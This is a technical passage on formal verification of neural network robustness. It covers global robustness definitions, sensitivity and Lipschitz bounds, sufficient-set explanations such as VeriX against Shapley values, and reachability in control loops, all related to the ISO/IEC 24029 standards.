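Wang and colleagues found no agreed definition of global robustness. The definitions in use all weaken the impossible formula, but in different ways.

In *Reluplex* (2017), named after their solver, Katz and colleagues introduced a definition that compares scores instead of labels: for any two inputs in D within ε of each other, no class's score may differ by δ or more. In the example network, y changes by at most twice the L∞ distance between two inputs (the next section covers such limits). With ε = 0.05, the values of y therefore differ by at most 0.1, and the property holds for every δ above 0.1. Yet two such inputs, (0.31, 0.2) and (0.29, 0.2), are classified as A and B respectively. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that score stability does not capture what matters for a classifier, which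 is that the classification stays the same. Researchers still use the definition, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses it as its test case.

Any property of pairs also takes a lot of computation to prove. The verifier must analyze two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and over a large domain it can determine in advance whether a ReLU is active or inactive for fewer of them. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

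Leino and colleagues let the network decline to answer by adding an abstaining class, written ⊥. They require that two inputs within ε of each other receive the same label unless at least one of them receives ⊥. Their construction gives an answer only if the highest score leads by more than the scores could shift when the input changes by up to ε/2.

With ε = 0.08, the example network answers A if y is above 0.08, answers B if y is below −0.08, and abstains in between. Two inputs within 0.08 of each other have values of y at most 0.16 apart, so one cannot be answered A and the other B. The network abstains on about 11% of the unit square of inputs. At ε = 0.12 it also abstains on (0.1, 0.8), where y is −0.1, although the nearest input labelled A is 0.4 away. A network that always abstains also satisfies the definition, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge, so the claim means little without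 the share of inputs that get an answer. On handwritten digits, with a Euclidean radius of 1.58, their method gave correct and certified answers for 63% of the test images.

Other researchers exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) defines a property that applies only when the network labels an input x with confidence above a threshold τ. Every input within ε of x must then get the same label. The paper measures confidence by softmax, which converts the network's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

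Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead use the winning score's lead over the next-highest score, and look for the smallest lead at which no permitted perturbation changes the label. In one experiment, they tested when blackening a 3 by 3 square in the middle of a digit could change the label from 2 to 3. They found the exact threshold within three hours. Estimates from sampled images were about a third of that threshold, so using them would have meant declaring unsafe predictions safe.

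A softmax threshold has its own weakness, because confidence depends on the scale of the scores. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the example network's confidence never exceeds about 0.75, so at τ = 0.8 no input qualifies and the network satisfies the property for any ε. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves every label the same but raises the confidence at (0.6, 0.2) from 0.57 to 0.95. The rescaled network fails the property at ε = 0.2, because (0.4, 0.4), at a distance of 0.2, is still labelled B. An assessor should ask what share of realistic inputs exceeds the threshold.

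Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, relax the requirement further by counting a pair of inputs as a violation only if the network is confident about both. They argue that a low-confidence answer can trigger a manual check. This is reasonable where someone does reject such answers, but the proof then depends on a procedure outside the network.

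Their tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs, whereas the earlier confidence-based method had reached 15. It also divides the problem into smaller ones, using overlapping pieces of the domain. Cutting the domain in two, as at radius 0.14 above, would be unsound here because neither half would contain both inputs of a pair that lies across the cut. For a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor values, with ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.9, TwoSafe proved the relaxed property in 11 seconds but ran out of time after two hours on the stricter one. A "global" property can still cover only a small region, as in the tests on a collision-avoidance network, where two of the five inputs varied by only 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

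*gRoMA* (2023) measures the probability that a randomly drawn input and a second input within ε of it receive scores that differ by at most δ, but does not prove that every such pair does. Like an average error rate, this probability depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the domain.

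## Sensitivity: how far the output may move

A stability proof shows that a classifier's label stays the same, but not how much its scores change. For a network that outputs a quantity, stability is often the wrong requirement. A network that estimates a car's braking distance should give a larger answer at a higher speed, and the developer needs to know how much larger. ISO/IEC call this sensitivity, defined in entry 3.6 of Part 2 as the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change.

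### The definition and its note

The note under this definition contradicts it. By the definition, a more sensitive network is one whose output varies more, but in the published note ISO/IEC write that such a network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", where one would expect "more likely". The 2022 draft was correct, since ISO/IEC described sensitivity there as "responding to change when input change is informative". They later rewrote the notes on stability and sensitivity to match each other, and probably carried "less likely" over from the stability note, where it is correct. An assessor should go by the definition.

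In subclause 5.4.1, ISO/IEC describe an analysis that determines how much the system varies and which inputs influence the variation (the next section covers the ranking of inputs). The developer then compares the result with the performance she expects. Low sensitivity is not a merit in itself, because the correct output may
change quickly. For the braking distance, the developer can calculate the correct output from physics. At a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/15 metres to stop, which is 60 metres at a speed of 30 and about 27 metres at 20. If the network's output can change by at most 1 metre for each extra metre per second, it can rise by only 10 metres between these speeds, while the true distance rises by about 33. The network must therefore be wrong by more than 11 metres at one or both speeds.

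ISO/IEC weakened one requirement between the 2022 draft and the published version. The draft attached an unconditional "shall" to proving boundedness by sensitivity analysis, which reads like a duty on every developer. In the published version, the "shall" applies only to developers who use sensitivity analysis to determine whether the network stays bounded, and it requires them to carry out the analysis over a domain. Little was lost, because boundedness alone is a very weak claim, since every ReLU network has a bounded output on a box with finite sides. The claim becomes informative only when it includes numbers, so the thresholds in the sensitivity criterion matter.

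### Range and rate

A developer can limit the output's movement in two ways. An output-range bound gives the lowest and highest values over the domain:

for every x in D, a ≤ f(x) ≤ b

A Lipschitz bound limits the rate of change, so that the output changes by at most L times as much as the input:

for every x and x′ in D, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. On the box with x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3, the example network's output ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and its Lipschitz constant is 2 for the L∞ distance.

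A range bound does not rule out sudden jumps. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1:

s(x) = ReLU(1000x − 700) − ReLU(1000x − 701)

The step network outputs 0 up to x = 0.7 and 1 from x = 0.701 onwards. For inputs from 0 to 1, the function f(x) = x has the same output range, but its Lipschitz constant is 1, while the step network's is 1,000. The difference would matter a great deal if the output were a steering command.

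The Lipschitz formula compares every pair of inputs. A local version compares each input only with the sample x₀ at the centre of a perturbation set. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that if the local version holds around every point, it is equivalent to the full Lipschitz condition, whatever the radius. A long path can be split into short steps, and the limits on the steps add up. The local version is weaker if it holds only around a single point. For example, the step network satisfies it around x₀ = 0 with L = 1.43, although the network's output rises a thousand times as fast as its input near 0.7.

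### From a rate to a proof

In the example network, y is linear for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. With only the first ReLU active, y = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, so raising x₁ by t and lowering x₂ by t raises y by 2t. With only the second active, y = 0.9 − x₁ − x₂, and with both active, y = 0.9 − 2x₂. In each of these cases, an L∞ change of t can move y by up to 2t. With neither active, y is constant. L is therefore exactly 2 over the whole plane.

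At the reference input, y is 0.3, which is class A's winning margin. An input change of less than 0.3/2 = 0.15 cannot bring y down to 0, so the label holds within that radius. This equals the maximal radius from the previous section, but an exact L does not always give the maximal radius. Suppose the step network's label changes where its output passes 0.5. At x = 0.6 the margin is 0.5, and dividing by 1,000 gives a radius of 0.0005, although the nearest label change is about 0.1 away. With more than two classes, L has to bound how fast the gap between the winning score and each other score can change.

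These certificates are attractive because they are fast to compute. Once someone has proved a value for L, each new input needs only one run of the network and one division. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that a certificate only has to supply one radius within which the classification is robust, and that it needs no separate verification algorithm.

ISO/IEC consider a sensitivity criterion especially suitable for regression and interpolation, where it often allows "a direct proof against a ground truth". A bound on L can supply such a proof. Suppose tests of the braking-distance network at speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, in steps of 0.1, show errors of at most 0.5 metres, and a verifier proves that the network's L is at most 5. The true distance changes by at most 4 metres for each extra metre per second. Every speed in the range is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the error can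 grow by at most (5 + 4) × 0.05 = 0.45 metres between tests. The error is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 metres at every speed in the range.

### Bounding L in practice

A large network has too many linear pieces to list. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) notes that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and exact methods can take exponential time. Most developers therefore use an upper bound, which is safe because overestimating L only underestimates the radius.

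The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in its input. ReLU never stretches a change. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this product the "trivial bound". The example network first computes x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, and an input change of t can move either by 2t. The output layer subtracts one from the other, so if they moved by 2t in opposite directions, y would move by 4t. The product is therefore 2 × 2 = 4, and the radius falls to 0.3/4 = 0.075.

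No input change produces this worst case, because moving x₁ − x₂ by 2t requires the two inputs to move in opposite directions, which leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged. Such overestimates can compound, and a factor of two at each of ten layers would make the bound about a thousand times too large. Under the Euclidean distance, however, the product is exact in this example. Each layer has norm √2, so the product is 2, and y changes at that rate where both ReLUs are active.

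Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, takes more account of how the layers fit together. LipSDP, a method of this kind that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the fact that the slope of an activation function lies between two limits, 0 and 1 for ReLU. If a ReLU's input changes by a and its output by b, then b lies between 0 and a, or equivalently b² ≤ ab. The method combines these quadratic inequalities with the network's weights in one matrix condition and looks for the smallest number t that satisfies it. The Lipschitz constant is then at most √t, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out.

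This gives tighter bounds than the product of norms. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), the matrix of multipliers for the inequalities must be diagonal because researchers had found counterexamples to the full-matrix version, so an assessor should ask which version produced a given bound. The matrix condition grows with the network, so large networks take a lot of computation. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* proposes working through the network in parts while still obtaining strict upper bounds.

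A bound can also be tighter if it only has to hold near one input. Within 0.1 of the reference input, x₁ + x₂ − 1 never exceeds 0, so the second ReLU stays at zero and can be ignored. The layer product for the rest of the network is 2 × 1 = 2. Dividing the margin by 2 gives 0.15, but this value of L holds only within 0.1, so the proven radius is 0.1, which is still larger than 0.075. Shrinking the region further would not help here, because the region already limits the radius.

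Sampling slopes takes much less computation than bounding them. CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, samples slopes near an input and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest one. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describe a method of this kind, which estimates a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. But an estimated lower bound may lie above the true value. If the estimate of L is too small, the radius comes out too large and may include perturbations that change the decision.

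In the step network, 500 random points between 0 and 1 all miss the steep stretch about 61% of the time. Every sampled slope is then 0, so the estimate of L is also 0, which wrongly implies an infinite radius. ISO/IEC recommend such methods for comparing models, but "not in isolation as an absolute assessment".

### Four definitions of robustness

Researchers use the word "robustness" for both limits on scores and limits on labels. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four definitions, each of which applies to every input x within ε of a sample x₀. The last column gives the nearest term in Part 2.

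| Definition | Requirement | Nearest term in Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | The output stays within δ of f(x₀) | Sensitivity with a threshold, or stability of a regression |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output changes by at most L times the input change | Sensitivity, expressed as a rate |
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score | Stability of a classifier |
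| Strong classification robustness | The correct class's score is above η | Stability with a minimum confidence |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε. The converse is false, because standard robustness allows the whole change in output to happen very close to x₀. Casadio and colleagues say that some models with standard robustness are not Lipschitz robust for any L. This is true of functions that jump, but every ReLU network is Lipschitz robust for some finite L, though that L may be large.

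Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5, because no class can score higher than one with at least half the probability. At η = 0.4, a class could meet the threshold with a score of 0.42 while another class scores 0.45.

Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues imagine a blurry digit that a network labels 7 with 51% confidence. If a small perturbation lowers the confidence to 49%, the label flips to 9 although the output has barely moved. If it raises the confidence to 91%, the label stays the same although the output has moved a lot. They argue that classification robustness gives the wrong result in both cases. Their argument is persuasive when another program uses the confidence, but someone who sees only the label will care about the flip.

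They also tested whether training for one definition helps with another. They trained small networks of 100 ReLUs each on images of clothing and of traffic signs, and used the verifier Marabou to check whether the networks satisfied the definitions around test images. The table shows the percentage of images that satisfied classification and standard robustness, with clothing before the slash and traffic signs after it.

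| Definition checked | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification | Trained for standard | Trained for Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 34.0 / 4.5 |
| Standard | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 24.0 | 100.0 / 97.0 |

Training for the stronger Lipschitz property produced better standard robustness than training for standard robustness itself. Training for strong classification robustness hardly helped with the weaker classification property. However, the strong property did not strictly imply the weaker one here, because the networks' scores were not probabilities. Marabou could not handle softmax, so Casadio and colleagues limited the scores to between −100 and 100 instead.

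None of the networks satisfied Lipschitz robustness around any image, but every image would have passed with a large enough L. The 100% score also needs careful interpretation, because a network with a constant output would achieve it too. The network that scored 100% here gave the correct label throughout the perturbation set for only 34% of the images.

By contrast, randomly altered images satisfied standard robustness 100% of the time and strong classification robustness more than 98% of the time. Casadio and colleagues set these figures aside as deceptively high.

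They regard Lipschitz robustness as the most desirable of the four definitions but also the hardest to interpret. It is unclear what it means for a distance between probabilities to be at most twice a distance between images. The braking network doesn't have this problem, because L is the number of metres the output may move for each metre per second of change in the input. This supports the preference in Part 2 for sensitivity in regression and stability in decisions.

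### A separate property or a graded form of stability?

For regression, stability and sensitivity are hard to tell apart. A stability property can require the variation to stay under a threshold, and ISO/IEC describe the usual sensitivity criterion in the same way. A developer could label the same proof as either one.

A proof that a classifier's score y moves by less than the winning margin also proves that the label is stable. At (0.6, 0.2) the margin is 0.3, so proving that y moves by less than 0.3 is enough. At (0.31, 0.2) the margin is 0.01, so the same proof doesn't establish that the label is stable. An assessor therefore needs to know the margin to treat sensitivity as a graded form of stability.

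A requirement to respond to informative changes would make sensitivity a property in its own right, but it would need to set a minimum output change as well as a maximum. ISO/IEC move away from this idea in the draft of Part 3, where they describe sensitivity as the ability "to produce outputs within a certain neighborhood", or as the variation of the model's confidence, when the inputs vary. Read literally, the first description means that a system is more sensitive if its output moves less, which is the opposite of the definition in Part 2.

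An example in the same draft comes closer to testing for a response. Adding a positive phrase to a text should raise a sentiment classifier's confidence that the text is positive, or at least not lower it by more than a threshold δ:

confidence(text + phrase) ≥ confidence(text) − δ

This property allows confidence to rise by any amount, whereas a limit in both directions would forbid a large rise. But a network that ignored the added phrase would also pass, because its confidence would not fall.

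## Relevance: which inputs drive the output

A sensitivity bound limits how far the output can move, but it doesn't identify the inputs that move it. This can matter even when the output is correct. A network that recognises boats by the water around them will label most photographs of boats correctly but fail on a boat in a dry dock. ISO/IEC call an input's influence its relevance, and define it in entry 3.8 of Part 2 as the "ordered relative importance of an input's impact on the output", compared with all other inputs. An "input" here means a single feature, such as one pixel, not the whole image.

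ISO/IEC added this entry after the 2022 draft, which defined stability and sensitivity but not relevance. The free preview of Part 2 ends before subclause 5.5, which sets out the relevance property and its criterion, so the rest of this section is based on entry 3.8 and the relevance clause in the draft of Part 3.

In that clause, ISO/IEC link relevance to whether an output is acceptable, which a person judges by analysing how the inputs influenced it. They warn that each analysis is valid for only one input and that interpretations can vary widely between inputs. A person has to interpret each result, so generalising over the domain amplifies that person's bias. For techniques, they refer to ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 specification that covers many kinds of explainability method.

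Entry 3.8 names no measure of impact and no domain, so a verifier has nothing to prove. "x₂ matters more than x₁" becomes true or false only after someone has chosen both. (A later section covers whether query formats can express an ordering at all.)

### Sufficient sets

The nearest notion with an exact definition is a sufficient set of inputs. A set S of features is sufficient for the label at a sample x₀ if fixing those features guarantees the label, however the others vary within the domain D:

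for every x in D, if x agrees with x₀ on S, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀))

If S is empty, this is the formula for stability around x₀. If S contains every feature, the formula is trivially true, because x₀ is the only input left. The interesting sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if they lose any one feature.

Researchers call a minimal set of this kind an abductive explanation, a prime implicant or a sufficient reason. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva with the first such explanations for neural networks, in 2019. Those networks were tiny, with a hidden layer of 15 or 20 units to tell two handwritten digits apart. The free features could take any value. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) instead lets each free feature change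 by at most ε, which makes D a perturbation set.

In the example network, take the reference input (0.6, 0.2), labelled A, and let ε be 0.2.

- With x₁ fixed at 0.6, x₂ ranges from 0 to 0.4 and y = 0.5 − x₂, which is at least 0.1. The label stays A.
- With x₂ fixed at 0.2, x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and y = x₁ − 0.3, which is also at least 0.1. The label stays A.
- With both free, (0.4, 0.4) gives y = −0.1, and the label changes to B.

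Both {x₁} and {x₂} are therefore minimal sufficient sets, and the definition gives no basis for ranking one input above the other. The slopes don't either, because near the reference input y rises by 1 per unit of x₁ and falls by 1 per unit of x₂.

The answer changes with the radius:

| ε | Minimal sufficient sets at (0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | The empty set |
| From 0.15 to just below 0.25 | {x₁} and {x₂} |
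| From 0.25 to just below 0.3 | {x₂} |
| 0.3 and above | {x₁, x₂} |

At 0.25, x₂ can change the label on its own by rising to 0.45, while x₁ has to fall by 0.3 to do the same. A developer could therefore reasonably rank x₂ first, but that order depends on her choice to rank features by the smallest change that flips the label.

At (0.9, 0.5), the label is B, both ReLUs are active, and y = 0.9 − 2x₂, so only x₂ has any local effect. When x₂ is 0.5, y stays at −0.1 for every value of x₁. At ε = 0.2, the only minimal set is {x₂}, since lowering x₂ to 0.3 changes the label to A. The two inputs therefore tie at one sample and have a strict order at another, which supports ISO/IEC's warning against generalising.

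### Finding a minimal set with a verifier

Wu, Wu and Barrett's tool VeriX finds a minimal set with one verifier call per feature. It starts with every feature fixed and goes through them in some order. For each feature, the verifier checks whether the label can change if this feature and all those already freed vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that the label stays the same, VeriX frees the feature. If the verifier finds a counterexample, VeriX adds the feature to the set and keeps the counterexample, which shows one way to change the label. One pass is enough, because a feature that could change the label with a few others free can still do so with more free.

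On the example network at ε = 0.2, if VeriX tests x₁ first, the verifier proves that x₁ can vary alone, then finds the counterexample (0.4, 0.4) when x₂ varies too, so the result is {x₂}. If VeriX tests x₂ first, the result is {x₁}.

The order also has a large effect on real images. Wu, Wu and Barrett ran VeriX on a network for handwritten digits, using the verifier Marabou and letting each free pixel change by up to 5% of the brightness range. When they tried pixels from least to most sensitive, the average set contained 180.6 of the 784 pixels and took about 175 seconds to find. With a random order, the average rose to 294.2 pixels. A single set therefore reflects the search as well as the network. The smallest of all minimal sets would depend less on the order, but finding it usually takes too much computation because there can be exponentially many minimal sets to compare.

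An incomplete verifier makes the sets larger. If it returns "unknown" for a feature, VeriX has to keep that feature fixed, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal. With DeepPoly, a form of abstract interpretation, the average set for the digits grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, while the time fell to about 106 seconds.

Wu, Li and colleagues developed a successor, VeriX+, that runs faster and tests pixels in a better order. It tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only when the verifier cannot free every pixel in it. Batching and their other changes cut the average time for one digit network from 439 to 42 seconds. To choose the order, VeriX+ varies each pixel alone by ε and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the winning class's score. It tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first, since they seem to matter least. For one traffic-sign network, the new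 order reduced the average set from 529.4 to 333.6 pixels.

This list of bounds is closer to entry 3.8 than the sufficient set is, because it ranks every pixel. But it considers each pixel in isolation, so it misses combinations. In the example network at ε = 0.2, the lower bound on y is 0.1 whichever input varies, so the list again ends in a tie. *Don't Lie to Me* (2023) also uses verified bounds to identify the pixels that drive a decision, so its results cover the whole perturbation set rather than a sample of it.

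Anchors, which uses samples instead of proofs, took only about 13 seconds per digit. Wu, Wu and Barrett tested 100 of its explanations by overlaying each with 1,000 other images, and 37 kept their label every time. They contrast this with the proofs from VeriX, but the comparison is not quite fair because an overlay can turn a black pixel white, whereas the proofs cover changes of at most 5%.

### Attribution scores can rank inputs differently

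Developers can also rank inputs with attribution scores, which give each feature a number for its contribution to the output. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are among the best known. To calculate them, one reveals the sample's feature values one at a time and tracks the average output over all inputs that match the values revealed so far. A feature's Shapley value is the change in this average when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features.

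These values can contradict the sufficient sets. Consider a function of two yes/no inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

At (1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing x₁ alone guarantees this output, but fixing x₂ alone does not, so {x₁} is the only minimal sufficient set. The average of all four outputs is 1.5. Revealing x₁ first lowers the average to 1, and revealing x₂ then changes nothing. Revealing x₂ first lowers it to 0.5, and revealing x₁ then raises it to 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of −0.5 and 0.5, which is 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of 0 and −1, which is −0.5. Shapley values thus give all the credit to x₂, even though fixing x₁ is what guarantees the output.

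*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can misrepresent which features are relevant, so a more accurate approximation would not remove these errors. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant to the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones.

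In this argument, a feature is "irrelevant" only if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Wu, Wu and Barrett use the word for every feature outside the one set that VeriX finds. In the example network at ε = 0.2, their usage would make either x₁ or x₂ irrelevant, depending on the order in which VeriX checks them, although both are relevant under the stricter definition.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they answer a different question. In the table above, learning that x₂ is 1 rules out an output of 4, which is information about the output even though it doesn't guarantee a particular value. A defender can also argue that an existence proof doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to further research.

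She can also question the domain. If the combination (0, 1) never occurs, x₂ is 1 only when x₁ is 1, so fixing x₂ at 1 also guarantees the output, and x₂ is no longer irrelevant. Wu, Wu and Barrett make a related complaint that earlier formal explanations allow any input in the feature space, however unrealistic.

These replies convincingly defend Shapley values as a summary of average behaviour. But an assessor may have to know whether an input can change the decision, and a Shapley value of zero doesn't guarantee that it can't. The phrase "impact on the output" in entry 3.8 fits both rankings, so two developers could apply it to the function in the table and put x₁ and x₂ in opposite orders.

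### Is relevance a robustness property?

The best reason to count relevance as a robustness property is that a network can give stable answers for the wrong reason. Wu, Wu and Barrett imagine a diagnostic network that supposedly depends only on a patient's skin lesions but gives different diagnoses to patients with similar lesions and different skin tones. If skin tone is one of the input features, a verifier can check whether the lesion features alone determine the diagnosis. A counterexample in which only the skin tone differs would expose the bias.

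An empty sufficient set also means that the network is locally robust. Wu, Li and colleagues compared an ordinary digit network with one trained on deliberately altered images. Among correctly classified test digits, the share with an empty set rose from 4% in the ordinary network to 52.3% in the other, and the average size of the remaining sets fell from 177 to 128 pixels. Misclassified digits in the ordinary network had much larger sets, averaging 399 pixels. Set size can therefore serve as a rough measure of robustness, although it depends on the search order and doesn't rank the inputs.

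One objection to using relevance is that it has no pass condition. No particular number of pixels is correct, so a person has to look at the set and decide whether the network relied on the right ones. This can be hard to judge. For example, the VeriX set for a handwritten 2 includes black background pixels that might look like a mistake, but the network needs some of them to rule out a 0 or a 3, which would have white strokes there.

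Wu, Wu and Barrett had to interpret a similar result for a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from a taxiway's centreline. Besides the painted lines, the sets included an area at the bottom middle of the image. They explain that the network has to detect whether the centreline is there. This is plausible, but the proof establishes only that each set is sufficient, and someone with a different intuition could see the inclusion of that area as a defect.

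ISO/IEC is ambivalent about relevance. It includes relevance among the robustness properties in both parts, but its draft of Part 3 recommends direct pass/fail tests for stability, sensitivity and reachability without mentioning relevance. Numalis, a French company whose chief executive edits the 24029 series, separates relevance from the other three properties more explicitly. Undated slides for its verification software list those three under "Robustness" and relevance under "XAI" (explainable AI). The slides are marketing material and don't represent the committee's position, but their grouping is consistent with the draft.

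A developer can supply the missing pass condition by naming, before the analysis, a set W of input features that must not affect the decision. The label of a sample x₀ must then stay the same when only the features in W vary. This is a stability property with a smaller perturbation set, and it holds exactly when the features outside W form a sufficient set.

Such a local proof can still miss a dependence. Suppose W contains only x₂. At (0.6, 0.2) with ε = 0.2, varying x₂ alone never changes the label, so the network passes. But if x₁ is 0.4, the label is A when x₂ is 0.2 and B when x₂ is 0.4. To show that W never matters, the developer has to compare pairs of inputs across the domain:

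for every x and x′ in D, if x and x′ differ only in W, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

A useful classifier cannot be stable everywhere, but it can satisfy this formula by ignoring the features in W and assigning different labels based on the others. Like other properties of pairs, the formula takes a lot of computation to prove. Someone must still judge which features belong in W, but an assessor can examine that choice before anyone runs the verifier.

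## Reachability: which states a controlled system can enter

Stability, sensitivity and relevance all concern a single pass through the network. When a network steers a vehicle, each output changes the vehicle's position and therefore the next input, so small errors can add up over many passes. ISO/IEC include a fourth property, reachability, for this setting. Entry 3.11 of Part 2 defines it as whether an AI agent can reach a set of states in a given environment.

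### States, agents and a clash of terms

A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. Whether an agent can reach a state depends on the states it can start from and the time it has, but the definition of reachability leaves out both. A car that cannot hit the vehicle ahead within five seconds may still hit it within ten.

The ISO/IEC draft of 2022 had a subclause on reachability but did not define the term. The free preview ends before the published subclause, 5.6, so this section relies on entry 3.11 and the draft of Part 3. Part 2 calls a neural network a particular type of AI agent, whereas in the draft of Part 3 the agent uses a neural network to control itself. The second wording is easier to apply because position and speed belong to the car, not the network.

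Verification researchers also use "reachability analysis" to mean finding the set of outputs that a network can produce from a set of inputs, with no control loop involved. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2017) and *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) both use the word in this sense. It has the same sense in a result cited in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), that reachability is NP-complete even for the simplest neural networks. By contrast, *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) is about networks used as controllers.

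For a network with a single output, reachability analysis of the network alone computes the same output-range bound described in the section on sensitivity. An assessor who reads that a supplier carried out reachability analysis should therefore ask whether it included a model of the environment.

### The loop as a formula

Control engineers call the thing under control the plant. If f is the network, g the model of the plant and sₖ the state after k steps, then

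sₖ₊₁ = g(sₖ, f(sₖ))

The safety property needs an initial set I, an unsafe set U and a number of steps K:

for every s₀ in I and every k from 0 to K, sₖ is not in U

Without the limit K, the property must hold forever. If wind or sensor noise disturbs the system, g takes the disturbance as another argument, and the formula must hold for every permitted disturbance. The formula also assumes that the network receives the true state, but many real systems must estimate it from camera images (a later section covers these systems).

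Developers also want to know whether a system arrives where it should. To show that a spacecraft will dock, for example, they have to show that every run from the initial set ends in the goal set. This is a stronger requirement than the one in entry 3.11, which is about what an agent *can* reach.

To prove safety over K steps, a verifier encloses the reachable states one step at a time, as outlined in the first section, and checks that no enclosure overlaps U. If one does, the verifier returns "unknown".

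A proof for all time needs an invariant, which is a set that contains I, does not overlap U, and has no step leading out of it. A system that starts inside an invariant therefore never leaves it.

### Errors that fade and errors that add up

Suppose a network should output −s in order to bring the state s back to zero. A verifier has proved that for every s from −1 to 1, the output is within 0.1 of that value. The output is therefore u = −(s + e), where the error e is at most 0.1 in size. Let the plant be s′ = s + 0.5u. Substituting u gives

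s′ = 0.5s − 0.5e

If s is within b of zero, s′ is within 0.5b + 0.05 of it. Starting from b = 1, the bound falls to 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, and approaches 0.1. The interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant, since one step from anywhere in it ends within 0.55 of zero. The invariance also matters because the verifier proved the tolerance of 0.1 only on that interval, so the proof doesn't cover states outside it.

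A verifier that treats s and u as separate intervals ignores how u depends on s. With s between −1 and 1 and u between −1.1 and 1.1, it computes an upper bound of 1 + 0.55 = 1.55 for s′. No run reaches that value, because u is at most −0.9 when s is 1. But the proof cannot continue past the first step, because 1.55 is outside the interval on which the tolerance holds. Even if the tolerance held everywhere, this method would give a bound of about 63 after ten steps, while the true reachable set shrinks.

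The remedy is to track how each quantity depends on shared variables. Let s = α and e = 0.1β, where α and β each range from −1 to 1. Then u = −α − 0.1β. Half of α cancels in the next state, leaving s′ = 0.5α − 0.05β, which is at most 0.55. Sets described this way are called zonotopes. Verifiers also use polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of such variables, and Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the remaining error.

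Suppose the plant is s′ = s + u, where u is the network's output, and the state should stay where it is, so the correct output is always 0. The network outputs 0.01 whatever its input. It satisfies any one-step error bound of 0.01, and because its output is constant, it is perfectly stable and has a Lipschitz constant of 0. But after 100 steps it has moved the state by 1.0. If the unsafe set begins 0.5 from the starting state, the state reaches it at step 50, so the safety property holds only for the first 49 steps.

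The difference comes from how each loop handles earlier errors. Each step of the first loop halves their effect, so a constant error of 0.1 can never shift the state by more than 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + … = 0.1. Nothing in the second loop removes earlier errors.

Reachability differs from stability and sensitivity more than the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 suggests. The draft says that reachability can be seen as a variation of either property with the agent in a loop. It correctly distinguishes the test data: inputs in a reachability test form a coherent sequence, while tests of the other two properties treat inputs as independent. But the drifting network is stable and still unsafe. Stability isn't necessary for safety either. A controller that outputs −0.1 when s is above zero and +0.1 otherwise is unstable at zero, where its output jumps, yet with the plant s′ = s + u it keeps any state that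 starts within 0.1 of zero within that range forever.

### ACAS Xu, one network at a time

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues used an experimental neural version of it as their main test case, and many verification papers since have done the same. (A later section looks at the files in which the networks and properties circulate.)

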